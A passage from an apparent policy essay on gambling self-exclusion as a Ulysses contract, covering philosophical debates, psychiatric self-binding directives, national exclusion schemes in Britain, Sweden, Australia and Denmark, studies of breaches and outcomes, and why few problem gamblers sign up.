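The Saturday message looks more like weakness of will. Long (2025), in *The ethics of anti-love drugs qua precommitment strategy*, uses two diners to distinguish this from a change of mind. A diner who switches from one pizza to another has merely changed his mind. A diner who was determined to eat healthily, and orders a burger at the last minute, has given up a resolution, which is an intention he formed to withstand that very temptation. Both June messages could use the same words, which would make it hard for the bank to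 tell which kind it had received.

### The self-exclusion problem

Long (2023), in *Theorising Gambling Self-Exclusion Agreements*, shows that the bank can't justify following the man's January request by saying that he isn't capable of deciding on Saturday night. If he lacks the capacity to decide whether to gamble, someone should stop him whether or not he ever asked. Otherwise, he has made two valid decisions, and the bank needs a reason to follow the earlier one. Long calls this the self-exclusion problem.

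Most advance healthcare directives avoid the charge of paternalism because they apply when the patient can no longer make decisions, for instance because of dementia. A gambler usually keeps his legal capacity and can say what he wants. Long accepts that a relapsed gambler's capacity is open to dispute, but thinks any loss of it may be confined to gambling.

Some writers would therefore allow Ulysses contracts only when people expect their judgement to fail. *Is There an Ethical Dilemma in Xenotransplantation?* rejects them for recipients of animal organs, who have no reason to expect a spell of irrationality. Lundahl, Helgesson and Juth (2020), in *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder*, argue that "self-paternalism" is still paternalism if the patient is competent when the doctors overrule them. They take no position on other diagnoses but note that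 doctors generally regard people with substance addictions as competent too.

Standing and Lawlor (2019), in *Ulysses Contracts in Psychiatric Care*, reply that competence comes in degrees. A patient can pass the usual test both when he makes the contract and when he later tries to override it, yet still be less competent the second time. They discuss people "spiralling" towards a relapse, and they include addiction among the relevant illnesses. They suggest that if someone with a history of relapses has made a careful Ulysses contract, doctors could require more competence than usual before letting him override it.

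This is a good answer to Long's dilemma. The man could be competent enough on Saturday that nobody should stop him without a prior request, but not competent enough to cancel one. The January request would then affect whether someone should stop him.

An argument from competence doesn't help the bank on Tuesday, because the customer is probably at least as competent then as he was in January. His earlier decision may even have been the rasher one. Judging by Gamstop's World Cup figures, many people seem to ask for a block while they are still upset about their losses. Someone who requests one the morning after losing $2,000 isn't obviously thinking more clearly than he will be five months later.

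The bank also cannot favour earlier decisions as a general policy. As Long points out, a casino could then put a promise never to self-exclude in its terms and conditions and hold gamblers to it.

Another proposal, which Long takes from the philosopher John Davis, is to look for a "resolution preference" about what others should do if a person's wishes conflict. The man expressed one in January when he told the bank to ignore him later. But in June he can withdraw that too, and say he now wants the bank to follow his latest message. He would then need a third preference to choose between the first two, and he could change his mind about that as well. Davis responds that nobody can respect the autonomy of a person in this position, and that this is the person's own problem. Long calls this flippant, and it doesn't help the bank decide which request to follow.

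Long concludes that self-exclusion must rest on a value judgement that not gambling is better than gambling, at least for people who have excluded themselves. He compares it with selling yourself into slavery, where an earlier choice also overrides a later one. People accept self-exclusion and reject voluntary slavery, he argues, because they approve of what self-exclusion achieves and abhor slavery. If Long is right, the January request doesn't answer the charge of paternalism. It only makes the paternalism less insulting, because the bank is acting on the man's own earlier opinion that he shouldn't bet.

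### Appealing to what he still wants

The bank would have a stronger case if the block served something the man wants in June. Andreou (2008), in *Making a Clean Break*, argues that this is possible in some cases of addiction. Given certain problematic preference structures, holding someone to a Ulysses contract can serve their current concerns and commitments, so it needn't favour past preferences over present ones.

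A preference cycle is one structure that would fit. Suppose that in June the man would rather bet tonight and quit tomorrow than quit now, since one more night costs him little. He would also rather bet for two nights than one, for three than two, and so on. But he would much rather quit now than bet for another 200 nights. If $B_n$ means betting on $n$ more nights and then quitting, and $\prec$ means that he prefers the option on the right, his preferences are

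$$B_0 \prec B_1 \prec B_2 \prec \dots \prec B_{200} \prec B_0$$

He has all these preferences at once. If he follows them one night at a time, he will bet for 200 nights and end up with something he already thinks is worse than quitting now, so a block helps him by his own present standards. In the earlier model of present bias, by contrast, his preferences change as the bet gets closer, so someone has to choose between the old and new ones.

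Even when his preferences form a cycle, the block satisfies one by frustrating another, so the bank needs a reason to side with his wish to quit. A commitment to quitting that he still holds would be such a reason. He seems to have one on Saturday, since he was praising the block on Friday. On Tuesday he wants to make one $10 bet and doesn't expect a long series of bets to follow. He may be wrong, but his current preferences no longer form a cycle, so this argument gives the bank no reason to keep the block.

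Van Willigenburg and Delaere (2005), in *Protecting autonomy as authenticity using Ulysses contracts*, argue that for psychiatric patients whose disorders come in episodes, a Ulysses contract protects authenticity rather than the ability to manage themselves. Authenticity here means being guided by the concerns that make you who you are, which are deeper than preferences. If being a dependable father is central to how the man sees himself, and he asked for the block after gambling away the money for his daughter's school trip, then on Saturday the block protects that concern from a passing urge.

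The request alone doesn't show that he has any such concern. He may only have wanted to spend less, as many Gamstop users do. Long gives a more awkward example, a gambler who self-excludes because his wife threatens to divorce him, although he really values a life of indulgence. Respecting his authentic values would then be a reason to let him bet.

Bell (2015), in *Thwarting the diseased will*, objects that Ulysses contracts divide a person into a rational present self and an irrational later self, which reproduces one particular idea of addiction and makes it seem natural. Applied crudely to the bank's customer, this division would treat what he wrote in January as rational and anything he writes in June as a symptom. He could never persuade the bank that he had recovered, because arguing would make him seem more ill.

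Schelling noticed a bias of this kind in himself. He thought it obvious that people should get up when the alarm goes off, but he only wrote about it when he was awake, so the self that would rather stay in bed had no say. People who design gambling blocks may have a similar bias, since they are presumably not gambling while they design them.

Bell's criticism is a serious problem for any scheme that gives the earlier request automatic authority. It is less of a problem for Andreou, whose argument can apply to one person with conflicting wishes at a single moment. It is also only a small problem for Franklin-Hall's *Binding the Self* (2023), which gives the earlier self no special status. Franklin-Hall argues that a person has the authority to make a Ulysses contract only insofar as her earlier will better expresses the values she still has than her later will does.

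On Saturday the man still wants to be rid of gambling, and the January request expresses that better than his midnight message. On Tuesday the June message probably expresses what he wants better than the January request does. He still cares about controlling his gambling, and he has reason to think he can do so while making a $10 bet. If he had stopped caring and wanted to gamble heavily, the bank would have to let him do that too, however much it upset his sister. Some people will find that hard to accept, but it shows that the argument does not depend on disapproval of gambling.

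Franklin-Hall's condition also rules out enforcing the casino's clause, because a promise never to self-exclude would rarely express a gambler's continuing values better than his later wish to stop does. So one can enforce the January request and reject the clause without deciding that gambling is bad.

Long might reply that the value judgement comes back when someone decides which values a person still has. He makes a similar complaint about the philosopher Neil Levy, who identifies an addict's real will with the part of him that plans ahead. The complaint is that a lifelong taste for risk could also be someone's real will. That is a fair criticism of anyone who assumes that the planner is always right, but Franklin-Hall's condition doesn't require that assumption. I would count it as the most convincing of these accounts if not for a practical difficulty that Long also raises. Casino staff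 can't know a customer's reasons, so they have to treat both of his decisions as equally autonomous.

An assistant that reads the man's messages would have more information than a casino does, and might find what he told his sister on Friday. But it would then be deciding which of his values are really his. That judgement is far more personal than whether he has made too many deposits, and he didn't agree to it when he asked for a block on payments.

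A delay avoids some of the difficulty. Standing and Lawlor compare a patient who is spiralling to a man walking towards a damaged bridge. If nobody can shout a warning, a passer-by may hold him back long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage, but should then let him cross if he does. Similarly, the bank could keep the block in place on Saturday, ask the customer again a few days later, and lift it if he still wanted that, without needing any theory about his real self.

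A delay has drawbacks too. The man who writes on Tuesday might miss his race, and someone whose craving outlasts the delay will still be able to bet. The man also asked in January for a block until the end of the year, not a delay. But a delay makes the bank much less likely to override a genuine change of mind for months, and that matters more than missing one horse race.

### Evidence from psychiatric self-binding directives

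Some psychiatric patients can make Ulysses contracts, known as self-binding directives. While well, the patient tells clinicians to overrule any refusal of treatment during a future episode of severe illness. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey that the charity Bipolar UK sent to the 20,134 people on its mailing list in 2017. It drew usable answers from 932 people who said a professional had diagnosed them with bipolar disorder. Of these, 77% thought self-binding was definitely or probably a good idea, 13% were neutral and 10% were against it.

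The researchers then analysed the reasons that 565 people gave in their own words. In this smaller group, 82% were in favour. Of the people in favour, 89% said that illness distorted their thinking, and many described the change as a clear break from how they thought when they were well. Only 13% of them mentioned practical benefits such as getting treatment or reducing risk. So they were mostly arguing that their refusals while ill didn't represent what they thought, rather than that treatment was good for them and the refusals therefore didn't matter.

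Of the 65 people who rejected the idea of a directive, 26 said their thinking could still be valid when they were unwell. One said they enjoyed mania and were productive during it, but expected a psychiatrist to push for treatment anyway. About half of the 65 raised practical worries, for instance that a directive could be out of date by the time anyone used it.

The support is impressive, but the percentages should be read with some caution. Only 5.6% of the people on the mailing list completed a questionnaire, counting carers as well as patients. The question began with the statement that some people think a self-binding statement is a good idea, which may have encouraged agreement. Respondents then had to say whether others should respect a person's care plan even if the person no longer agreed with it during an episode. The question didn't mention force, and some people may have agreed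 with the principle without picturing themselves being held down.

Still, many respondents knew what compulsory treatment was like. Among the people who gave reasons, 36% of those in favour had experienced involuntary detention, compared with 25% of those against. The second figure represents only 16 people, so the difference may be chance, but there is no sign that support was weaker among people who had been detained.

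Applying the 77% to gamblers would be a mistake, because the bipolar patients' main reason for supporting self-binding was a marked change in their thinking during an episode, often involving mania or psychosis. On Saturday night the man may be tense and impulsive, but he knows who he is, what he is betting on and what he will lose. Long reports that some gamblers describe trance-like states and blackouts. These gamblers might give the same reason as the patients. Others would have a much weaker case for telling the bank to ignore them.

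The Netherlands has had a law on self-binding directives since 2008. *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (Van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues, 2023) reports that few people complete a directive and that clinicians rarely provide compulsory care on the basis of one. The paper attributes this to complicated rules, a lack of help with drafting, and many patients and professionals knowing little about the directives. Low uptake therefore doesn't show that patients dislike the idea.

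The rules for self-binding directives are demanding. In a three-country comparison also called *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues (2023) explain that an independent doctor must confirm that the patient has the capacity to make a directive. The directive must describe the circumstances that trigger treatment, the treatment itself, how long it may last and when it must stop. Getting legal authorisation to use the directive can then take more than four weeks, which is far too slow for a patient who wants doctors to step in at the first signs of mania.

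The January request would fall well short of the Dutch standard. The man specified what the bank should do and for how long, but nobody checked his capacity, and he didn't say what would justify ending the arrangement early. If he had written that the bank should release him after he finished treatment, the Tuesday message would cause no conflict.

Van Melle and colleagues interviewed seven patients with directives, thirteen professionals and a policy expert in the Netherlands. Most of the patients and professionals thought greater autonomy was the main benefit. One patient said that without a directive they would never seem dangerous enough for a hospital to step in. Few interviewees raised the objections that philosophers discuss, and Scholten and colleagues found the same in Germany and the UK. This is weak evidence against the objections, at least in the Dutch study, because people who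 think a directive would violate their rights are unlikely to have signed one.

Directives can also work without force. Scholten and colleagues note that relatives and clinicians can use a directive to remind patients of what they wanted when they were well, and persuade them to accept treatment voluntarily. The policy expert in the Dutch study said that for some patients, having a directive was enough to keep them in outpatient treatment. Similarly, the bank could answer the Saturday message by showing the man what he wrote in January and asking whether he still wants the block lifted. He might still say yes, and the interviews can't show how often such a reminder would be enough.

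## Changing one's mind, breaking the commitment and going elsewhere

If the man tells his bank in June that he still wants the block lifted, the bank can lift it at once, lift it after a wait, or refuse until the end of the year. Any opt-in scheme has to choose one of these. OpenAI lets users remove a trusted contact at any time, most people in the phone-limit experiment could extend a limit after waiting up to 20 minutes, and Gamstop doesn't let anyone leave before the term ends.

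A scheme that users can leave at any time fails when they most need it. In the earlier example, 300 of the 10,000 monitored sessions were compulsive, and the detector caught 240 of them with 485 false alarms, so 33% of its alerts were right. If people switch off the monitoring before half of their compulsive sessions but never before an ordinary one, the detector catches only 120 compulsive sessions with the same number of false alarms, and the share of alerts that are right drops to 20%.

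Barring a person from ending the commitment prevents this, but it overrides what he wants now, even when he has thought about leaving for weeks and has good reasons.

A delay before the block is lifted can help because of present bias. Suppose a night's betting gives the man $10 of pleasure and costs him $15 later, and his $\beta$ is 0.55, as in the gym example. Tonight the cost feels like $8.25, so he wants to bet. If lifting the block takes a week, the pleasure is in the future too and feels like only $5.50, so he has no reason to ask. But he might ask anyway, perhaps expecting to bet only on special occasions, and once the block is gone, the pleasure of betting is immediate again every night.

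### How national schemes let people leave

Neither Britain nor Sweden allows early exit, but they differ in what happens when the term ends. In Britain, under Gamstop's terms of use, the block continues for up to seven more years unless the user asks to end it, and Gamstop doesn't tell users when their term has expired. To leave, users have to get a code from their account and phone between 10am and 8pm, according to Gamstop's *My exclusion has expired. How do I remove it?*. They then wait at least 24 hours, so they can't start betting as soon as they decide to leave. Users who choose automatic renewal can turn it off only in the last six months of each five-year term. If they never do, the five-year terms add up to 25 years.

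Spelinspektionen, the Swedish gambling authority, offers blocks on Spelpaus that last 10 days, or one, three or six months, or an open-ended period of at least a year. Its *Information till licenshavare angående Spelpaus.se* explains that the fixed terms end automatically, while people on an open-ended block can log in and end it after 12 months. Someone finishing a one-month block can therefore bet again without doing anything first.

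Australia's BetStop, which covers online and phone betting, lets people leave early but makes the process slow. Under the procedure described in *Report of the Statutory Review of BetStop* (Eccles, 2025), a person can apply to leave after three months if they have discussed it with a counsellor, psychologist or GP and signed a statutory declaration saying so. They then wait seven days, during which they can withdraw the application.

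| Scheme | Terms available | Leaving early | When the term ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamstop (Britain) | 6 months, 1 year, 5 years, 5 years with renewal | Not allowed | Block continues until the user phones, then at least 24 hours more |
| Spelpaus (Sweden) | 10 days, 1, 3 or 6 months, open-ended | Not allowed | Fixed terms end automatically; open-ended blocks can end after 12 months |
| BetStop (Australia) | 3 months to a lifetime | After 3 months, with professional advice and a 7-day wait | Block ends automatically, after a reminder |

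About 2% of BetStop users have cancelled early. The 18% who chose three-month exclusions could not cancel, so the rate among everyone else is about 2.4%. The company running the register expected fewer cancellations, but they are still rare. The company also found that people with longer exclusions were more likely to cancel, which is unsurprising, since they have more time to change their minds and more to gain by leaving.

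The low rate doesn't show that the people who leave have thought it through. Campaigners told Eccles that cancelling had become too easy, particularly since people could make the declaration online, and the review recommended considering stronger evidence that the conversation with a professional took place.

In Denmark, people can ask to end a permanent exclusion after a year, but Spillemyndigheden's *FAQ about ROFUS* says they must log in again between 7 and 30 days later to confirm. Someone who asks on impulse and then loses interest stays excluded without having to do anything.

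*Online Self-Exclusion* (Carran, 2025) proposes an international code that follows the British approach. The code allows no early exit from a fixed term, requires an active step to return, and lets people end an indefinite exclusion only after five years. A working group of professionals and people with experience of gambling harm agreed on the code, and Casino Guru, a gambling affiliate company, paid for the project. The code is useful as expert opinion, but nobody has tested whether its exit rules work better than Australia's.

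The right rule probably depends on the length of the term. A three-month block does little harm even to someone who has recovered, but a five-year block could outlast the problem by years, so a slow exit like Australia's makes more sense for long terms. It may also attract people who would never agree to be locked in. When some companies suggested that BetStop should offer only lifetime exclusion, Eccles objected that this could put people off registering.

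### How often people gamble anyway

Verlik (2008) interviewed 300 self-excluders from seven Canadian provinces. Over half had broken their exclusion, and venues had detected fewer than half of those breaches. Casino staff had to recognise people by sight, so it was fairly easy to slip past them. Even so, two-thirds of participants rated the programme as somewhat or very effective.

*Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour*, a review, describes a later study of a scheme covering many venues, in which about a third of participants gambled somewhere they had excluded themselves from. Those who complied said they did so mainly because they feared embarrassment if staff caught them. That fear should be a much weaker deterrent online, where nobody sees a failed login.

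Online operators have to match names and other details instead of faces. Eccles reports that a match can fail because a customer opened an account under a shortened name or has out-of-date details on the register.

Of the 65 Spelpaus users in Håkansson and Widinghoff's survey, 25 (38%) had gambled while excluded. Because the sample is small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 28% to 51%. Some of the 25 hadn't bypassed the block. Nine had played land-based lotteries, which Spelpaus doesn't cover, and one had meant to give up only casino games and kept betting on horses. But 13 of the 65 (20%) had played at online casinos, which is much closer to what most people would call a breach.

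The survey probably overstates the problem, because it covered only frequent online gamblers and so left out anyone who had joined Spelpaus a year earlier and stopped completely.

The rate was higher among patients in treatment. *Multi-operator Self-exclusion as a Harm Reduction Measure in Problem Gambling* (Håkansson and Åkesson, 2022) reviewed the records of 74 people at a Swedish gambling clinic. Sixty had used Spelpaus, and 41 of those (68%) had gambled despite it. This sample is skewed too, since people whose self-exclusion had solved the problem would have had less reason to go to the clinic. The 68% is therefore a poor estimate for self-excluders in general, but a reasonable warning that people with severe problems may gamble despite self-exclusion. *Nationwide, Multioperator Self-Exclusion and Psychiatric Comorbidity in Patients with Gambling Disorder* found that patients who gambled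 despite Spelpaus more often had other psychiatric conditions than those who stopped.

None of these figures measures how much people gambled. Someone who used to bet every night and breaks the exclusion twice in six months counts as having breached it, though the exclusion may have helped him a great deal.

### What happens when the exclusion ends

*The Efficacy of Voluntary Self-Exclusions in Reducing Gambling Among a Real-World Sample* (Hopfgartner, Auer and colleagues, 2023) followed 3,203 customers of one British online casino. Of the 1,820 who excluded themselves for up to 38 days, 75.3% gambled there again, half of them within a week of the exclusion ending. Of the 1,383 who chose between 90 days and a year, only 12 (0.9%) returned during the study.

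To find out whether a short exclusion changed how much people bet, the researchers tried to match each self-excluder with a customer who hadn't self-excluded. Both had to be the same sex and in the same age group, play the same types of game, gamble on a similar number of days, and have wagered within 10% of each other over the previous month. The researchers found a match for 44% of the self-excluders. After a short exclusion, 52% of those who returned wagered more than their match, which is about what you would expect if the exclusion had made no difference.

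The typical amount wagered fell by about 40% among the returning self-excluders and about 45% among the matched customers. Without this comparison group, the exclusion would have looked like a success. However, the estimate is too imprecise to prove that short exclusions have no effect, since it is compatible with their lowering later wagers by 20% or raising them by 50%.

Even the finding that a quarter of customers never came back from a short exclusion is less encouraging than it seems, because 23% of the matched customers, who had no exclusion, also stopped gambling at the site.

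That can't explain the result for long exclusions, since 48% of the matches for that group continued to gamble there. But the exit rule may partly explain why almost nobody returned. If the casino's long exclusions stayed in force until customers asked to end them, as Gamstop's do, some people may not have bothered to ask. Others may have moved to another site. The people who chose long exclusions had also gambled less beforehand, so customers who chose 30 days might not have done as well if they had been forced to accept six months.

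Luquiens, Dugravot and colleagues (2019), in *Self-Exclusion among Online Poker Gamblers*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They studied 4,887 people who excluded themselves from the French poker site Winamax for the first time. In the four weeks before exclusion, these players lost an average of €398.50 and played for 32.8 hours. A year after the exclusion ended, they lost €32.30 and played for 6.3 hours over four weeks.

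The comparison group was much less similar, though. Luquiens and colleagues matched players on age, sex and how long they had held an account, but couldn't match them on gambling. The comparison players had lost an average of only €12.90 in the four weeks before, and this fell to €4.20. Losses dropped by 92% among self-excluders and 67% among the comparison players.

Part of the larger drop would probably have happened anyway, because people tend to exclude themselves after an unusually bad month, and the following months are usually better. When the researchers compared only the heaviest losers in each group, the effect on money was small and not statistically significant. But among the players who had spent the most time on the site, self-excluders cut their hours significantly more than the others. Both comparisons were unbalanced, with only 79 heavy losers and 185 heavy users of time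 who hadn't self-excluded.

The studies also measured different things. Luquiens and colleagues counted everyone, including people who never played again, while Hopfgartner and colleagues compared the wagers of people who had returned. Suppose 100 people each bet $100 a month before a block. If 75 come back and bet $100 a month again, average betting across all 100 has fallen by 25%, but it hasn't changed among the 75 who returned.

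The French exclusions were much longer too, averaging 614 days against 27 for the short British ones, and poker players may respond differently from casino players. The two studies suggest that a long exclusion often keeps people off the site, but there is little good evidence that a few weeks away changes how they gamble when they return. Similarly, a randomised trial by Caillon and colleagues, summarised by Hopfgartner and colleagues, found that a seven-day exclusion had no effect on how much money or time at-risk French gamblers spent gambling, although they felt more able to stop.

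### When gambling moves out of sight

Both studies covered only one company's accounts, so a customer who moved to a rival would have looked the same as one who had stopped gambling.

A national register doesn't stop people from gambling with unlicensed operators. At the Swedish clinic, 28 of the 41 patients who gambled despite Spelpaus had used unlicensed sites. Another nine had gambled under someone else's identity or in unlicensed venues. Håkansson's research is funded by Svenska Spel, a state-owned operator that competes with unlicensed sites, but these are simple counts from patient records and there is no obvious reason to doubt them.

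Blocking someone can therefore make them harder to monitor. The 28 patients who used unlicensed sites were 47% of those who had self-excluded. If the same share of compulsive gamblers in a monitored group moved all their betting to such sites, a detector that uses data from licensed accounts and normally catches 80% of cases would catch only about 43%. Deposits to their licensed accounts would also stop. A system that treated this as recovery might reassure the man's sister just when he was losing most.

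An assistant that reads bank transactions can detect more of this gambling, since it sees card payments to a site in any country. It would still miss bets made with cash, through a friend's account, or through a payment service with an uninformative name. Monitoring without a block should cause less of this displacement because the man can keep using his usual site. But if he has asked the assistant to tell his sister about every bet, he has a reason to hide bets from the assistant too.

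### What a scheme owes people whose request it has accepted

The possibility that an excluded gambler would have bet elsewhere has also affected what gamblers can recover in court. In *Calvert v William Hill* (2008), the greyhound trainer Graham Calvert sued the bookmaker William Hill after losing about £2 million. He had asked it to exclude him from telephone betting for six months. An employee agreed, but the company failed to put the exclusion in place.

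The High Court held that William Hill had no general duty to protect problem gamblers from their own losses. But it found that by accepting Calvert's specific request, William Hill had taken on a duty to carry it out with reasonable care, which it broke. Calvert still lost, because the judge found that he would have ruined himself with other bookmakers anyway. The Court of Appeal upheld the decision later that year.

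The first half of the ruling is a sensible standard for requested monitoring. A company that never offered to watch for compulsive betting hasn't promised anything, but one that accepts a request to message the man's sister should take care that the message goes out. It should also tell him if the monitoring stops working, for instance because his bank has disconnected the assistant, since he may have skipped other precautions because he was relying on this one.

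The more compulsive a gambler is, the more easily a bookmaker that failed to refuse him can argue that he would have lost the money elsewhere, so the people who most need the protection have the weakest claim. A national self-exclusion register weakens that argument, because other licensed bookmakers should have refused him too, but the bookmaker could still say that he would have used an unlicensed site.

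Regulators can punish an operator's failure without showing what the gambler would otherwise have done. In Sweden, operators must check the register every time a customer logs in, according to Spelinspektionen (2025). In Australia, a betting company that breaks the rules can face civil penalties or prosecution. If it argues in its defence that it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence, it has to prove this, according to ACMA, the regulator.

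Gamstop promises its users only "reasonable efforts" and says it isn't responsible for how operators implement the block. Users agree not to look for ways around it. Gamstop also warns in its terms that self-exclusion is "not intended to function as a replacement for willpower", though many people presumably sign up because their willpower has already failed.

Courts may not enforce a ban on early exit either. Carran notes that courts have sometimes treated a gambler's withdrawal as valid even though the scheme didn't formally allow it, and cites a 2015 English case, *Ritz Hotel Casino v Al Geabury*.

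### Treating a request to leave as a warning

A BetStop user can nominate up to five supporters, and BetStop's *What to expect* says that BetStop will tell them if the user tries to cancel early. The message reports the attempt and leaves each supporter to decide whether to talk to the user.

Only about one in ten active users have nominated anyone. People who cancelled early were less likely to have nominated someone, perhaps because the prospect of a message puts people off cancelling. People willing to tell their family may also already be more determined to stop.

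It is hard to say whether a request to leave suggests a compulsion, because people also leave when they have recovered. Suppose 25% of a monitored group have a compulsion. If they are twice as likely as the others to ask to leave, 40% of the people asking will have one. If they are half as likely, the figure is only 14%, and a request to leave is weak evidence against a compulsion. BetStop's published figures don't show which case is closer to the truth.

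Repeated requests are probably more informative. Eccles concluded that repeatedly registering and cancelling could be a sign of gambling harm, and ACMA reported significant harm among people who came on and off the register. Yet at the time of the review, anyone who had been on BetStop before was exempt from the three-month minimum and could cancel at any time. Eccles recommended applying the minimum to everyone.

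The timing of a request to leave may also matter, and a system can record it without reading anything private. A request sent two minutes after the bank refuses a deposit is more worrying than one sent on an uneventful day. Even so, a suspicious request better justifies a short wait, or a message the user agreed to in advance, than holding the user to the commitment indefinitely.

Some schemes still use a person's exclusion as a signal after the person leaves. For seven years after someone leaves, Gamstop tells operators that the person was once excluded, and operators may refuse them on that basis. Carran's code would have operators monitor returning gamblers more closely and require them to set financial limits for at least six months. Eccles wants betting companies to use returning customers' old records when looking for signs of harm.

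Many people in the British study resumed their old level of betting after a short exclusion, so there is a good case for monitoring them. But they asked for a block, and that block has ended. If a scheme intends to treat them as risky for years afterwards, it should say so clearly before they sign up, even though some will then decide not to.

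## People who never sign up and people who sign up under pressure

An opt-in scheme does nothing for people who never join. About 85% of the problem gamblers in the surveys pooled by Bijker and colleagues had not self-excluded. In the same team's earlier review of 24 surveys, only about one in five problem gamblers had sought help of any kind.

Other surveys give much higher figures for help-seeking. Gosschalk, Cotton and colleagues, in *Annual GB Treatment and Support Survey 2024*, report that 68% of British problem gamblers had used some treatment, support or advice in the past year. But they counted conversations with friends and family, and they surveyed an online panel, which tends to produce high gambling figures. *Motivating factors and barriers to help-seeking for casino gamblers* attributes the wide variation in estimates to differences in whom studies ask, what they count as help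 and what period they cover. One in five is therefore a reasonable figure for the pooled surveys, but individual surveys will vary with their methods.

### Why people don't sign up

Not knowing about self-exclusion schemes explains less of people's failure to sign up than it seems to. Bijker and colleagues estimate that 11% of adults know about self-exclusion, but that is probably too low, because it seems to count people who were never asked as unaware. Only about 12,400 of the 48,900 people in the five surveys they used were asked. Among those who answered, the share who knew about it ranged from 24% to 57% across the surveys.

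About 81% of problem gamblers knew about self-exclusion, but this estimate comes from only 149 people in two Queensland surveys, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 93%. If 81% know about it and 15% have used it, then about 19% of those who know have used it. Telling the rest about it would raise uptake only from 15% to 19%, assuming they responded in the same way. Even if awareness were 58%, uptake would rise only to about 26%.

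In March 2026, 39% of adults in Britain said they had heard of Gamstop, up from 29% in December 2020, according to TalkBanStop (2026), a partnership between Gamstop, a helpline charity and a maker of blocking software. The partnership warns that actual awareness is probably lower. Users often discovered the tools only once they were looking for help.

Reluctance seems to matter more. In *Multi-Venue Self-Exclusion for Gambling Disorders*, Pickering, Blaszczynski and Gainsbury (2018) asked 36 Australians why they had put off joining a scheme they already knew about. Half weren't ready to stop gambling, 47% wanted to win back their losses, 47% were too embarrassed, and 36% were in denial about their problem. Only 8% thought the process was too complicated. The median delay was 14 weeks, and participants in the wider study had a median gambling debt of A$30,000 by the time they joined.

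All 36 eventually signed up, so their answers may not apply to people who never do. Their scheme was also unusually easy to join, because one registration could cover up to 35 venues. In *'We are not the ones to blame'*, a German study, gamblers complained about having to exclude themselves from each gambling hall separately. Venues also lose revenue when a heavy gambler leaves, and *Context matters*, a review of qualitative research by Selin and Kauppila (2026), describes venue staff trying to talk gamblers out of excluding themselves.

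Shame also stops people from getting other kinds of help. Among British problem gamblers who didn't want help, the most common reason was stigma, mentioned by 24%, while 17% thought help wasn't relevant or suitable for them. Among everyone who scored at least 1 on the PGSI and didn't want help, the most common reason was that they didn't consider their gambling a problem (39%).

### Why opting in selects for insight

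A person usually has to recognise a problem before asking for help with it, so people who know they have a compulsion are overrepresented among those who opt in. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 people with a compulsion recognise it and 500 don't. If 28% of the first group and 2.4% of the second sign up, overall uptake is 15.2%, the same as in the pooled surveys. Of the 152 people who sign up, 140 know they have a problem, while 488 of the 500 who don't know are left without protection. They resemble the naive people in the economic model, who see no need for a commitment device.

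Those two rates are invented, but there is evidence that many problem gamblers misjudge their situation. In the British survey, 44% of them said that gambling had improved their finances over the previous three months, and only 23% said that it had made them worse. Some will have won money in that time, but gamblers as a group lose money, so it is hard to believe that winners outnumbered losers by nearly two to one among the people with the most serious problems.

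A Swedish survey, *Associations between Problematic Gambling, Gaming, and Internet Use*, found that problem gamblers were not significantly more likely than others to say they had ever felt a need for psychological treatment. This is weaker evidence, because someone can recognise a gambling problem without thinking of it as psychological.

People often recognise their problem late. *Characteristics of Gamblers Who Use the French National Problem Gambling Helpline* cites research showing that people mostly seek help once the harm is serious, often after running out of other options. An opt-in scheme may therefore reach the man with the seven deposits only after he has lost his savings, even if a detector could have flagged the pattern a year earlier.

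The surveys probably understate this problem, because the PGSI relies on what people say about themselves. A man who feels no guilt, thinks he can afford his losses and dismisses his wife's complaints may score 2. The survey would count him as a low-risk gambler who hasn't self-excluded, not as a problem gambler whom the scheme missed. So the real sign-up rate among people with a compulsion could be well below 15%.

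### Voluntary lists for people who don't want to be sold a gun

Several US states try to prevent suicides by letting people put themselves on a "do not sell" list, which stops firearm dealers from selling to them. Colorado became the fifth state to pass such a law, after Washington, Utah, Virginia and Delaware, and expected its list to open by the end of 2026, according to KUNC (2026).

Hardly anyone had joined the earlier lists when journalists checked. Bearing Arms (2022), a pro-gun website that quotes local newspapers, reports that 13 people had joined in Washington by July 2020 and five in Utah after 14 months. Virginia's list had 24 names in August 2022, according to Bearing Arms (2025), which had asked the state police. The site is hostile to these laws and the counts are old, but even a hundredfold increase would leave the lists tiny.

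Many more people support firearm lists than join them. The 2025 article cites a study in which about 56% of gun owners supported such lists. Supporting a list that other people might need is easier than joining one, which requires imagining yourself in a crisis that may never come. A gambler who joins Gamstop immediately stops losing money on licensed sites, but someone who feels well gets no immediate benefit from joining a firearm list.

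Joining also means dealing with officials. The Code of Virginia's *Voluntary enrollment and removal* section requires a written application to the state police. In Washington, people file a waiver with a court clerk, who checks their photo ID, according to the Washington State Legislature. They can also name someone for the clerk to contact if they try to buy a gun. Someone who is ashamed of having suicidal thoughts or distrusts the police may find even these modest steps a lot to ask.

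### Two kinds of people who don't ask

Some people who stay off a register are content with what they do, but others would like help and haven't asked for it. In the British survey, 68% of problem gamblers wanted to cut down or quit. If 15 out of every 100 problem gamblers have self-excluded, and all 15 are among the 68 who want to gamble less, then 53 of the 85 who haven't self-excluded (62%) also want to gamble less.

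This is a rough estimate, because the 15% comes mostly from Australia and the 68% from a British online panel. Wanting to gamble less also doesn't mean wanting a block, let alone software that reads your bank statements. But the estimate suggests that most problem gamblers who haven't signed up are not like Frankfurt's willing addict, who is happy with his addiction.

It may be right to leave the willing addict alone, even if he couldn't stop. If he knows how gambling harms him and still prefers his life with it, someone who interferes for his own good is replacing his judgement with theirs. His family may have good reason to protect the money they live on, but that is a reason to interfere for their sake rather than his.

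It's harder to know what to do about a man who is content only because he is mistaken. Suppose he thinks he is $2,000 up for the year when he is actually $9,000 down, so he hasn't endorsed the habit he really has. His bank could show him the correct total and leave the decision to him. If he is unconcerned and carries on, the case for leaving him alone is much stronger. The bank couldn't have learned from his failure to sign up whether he would still be content once he knew the total.

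### Signing up because someone else insists

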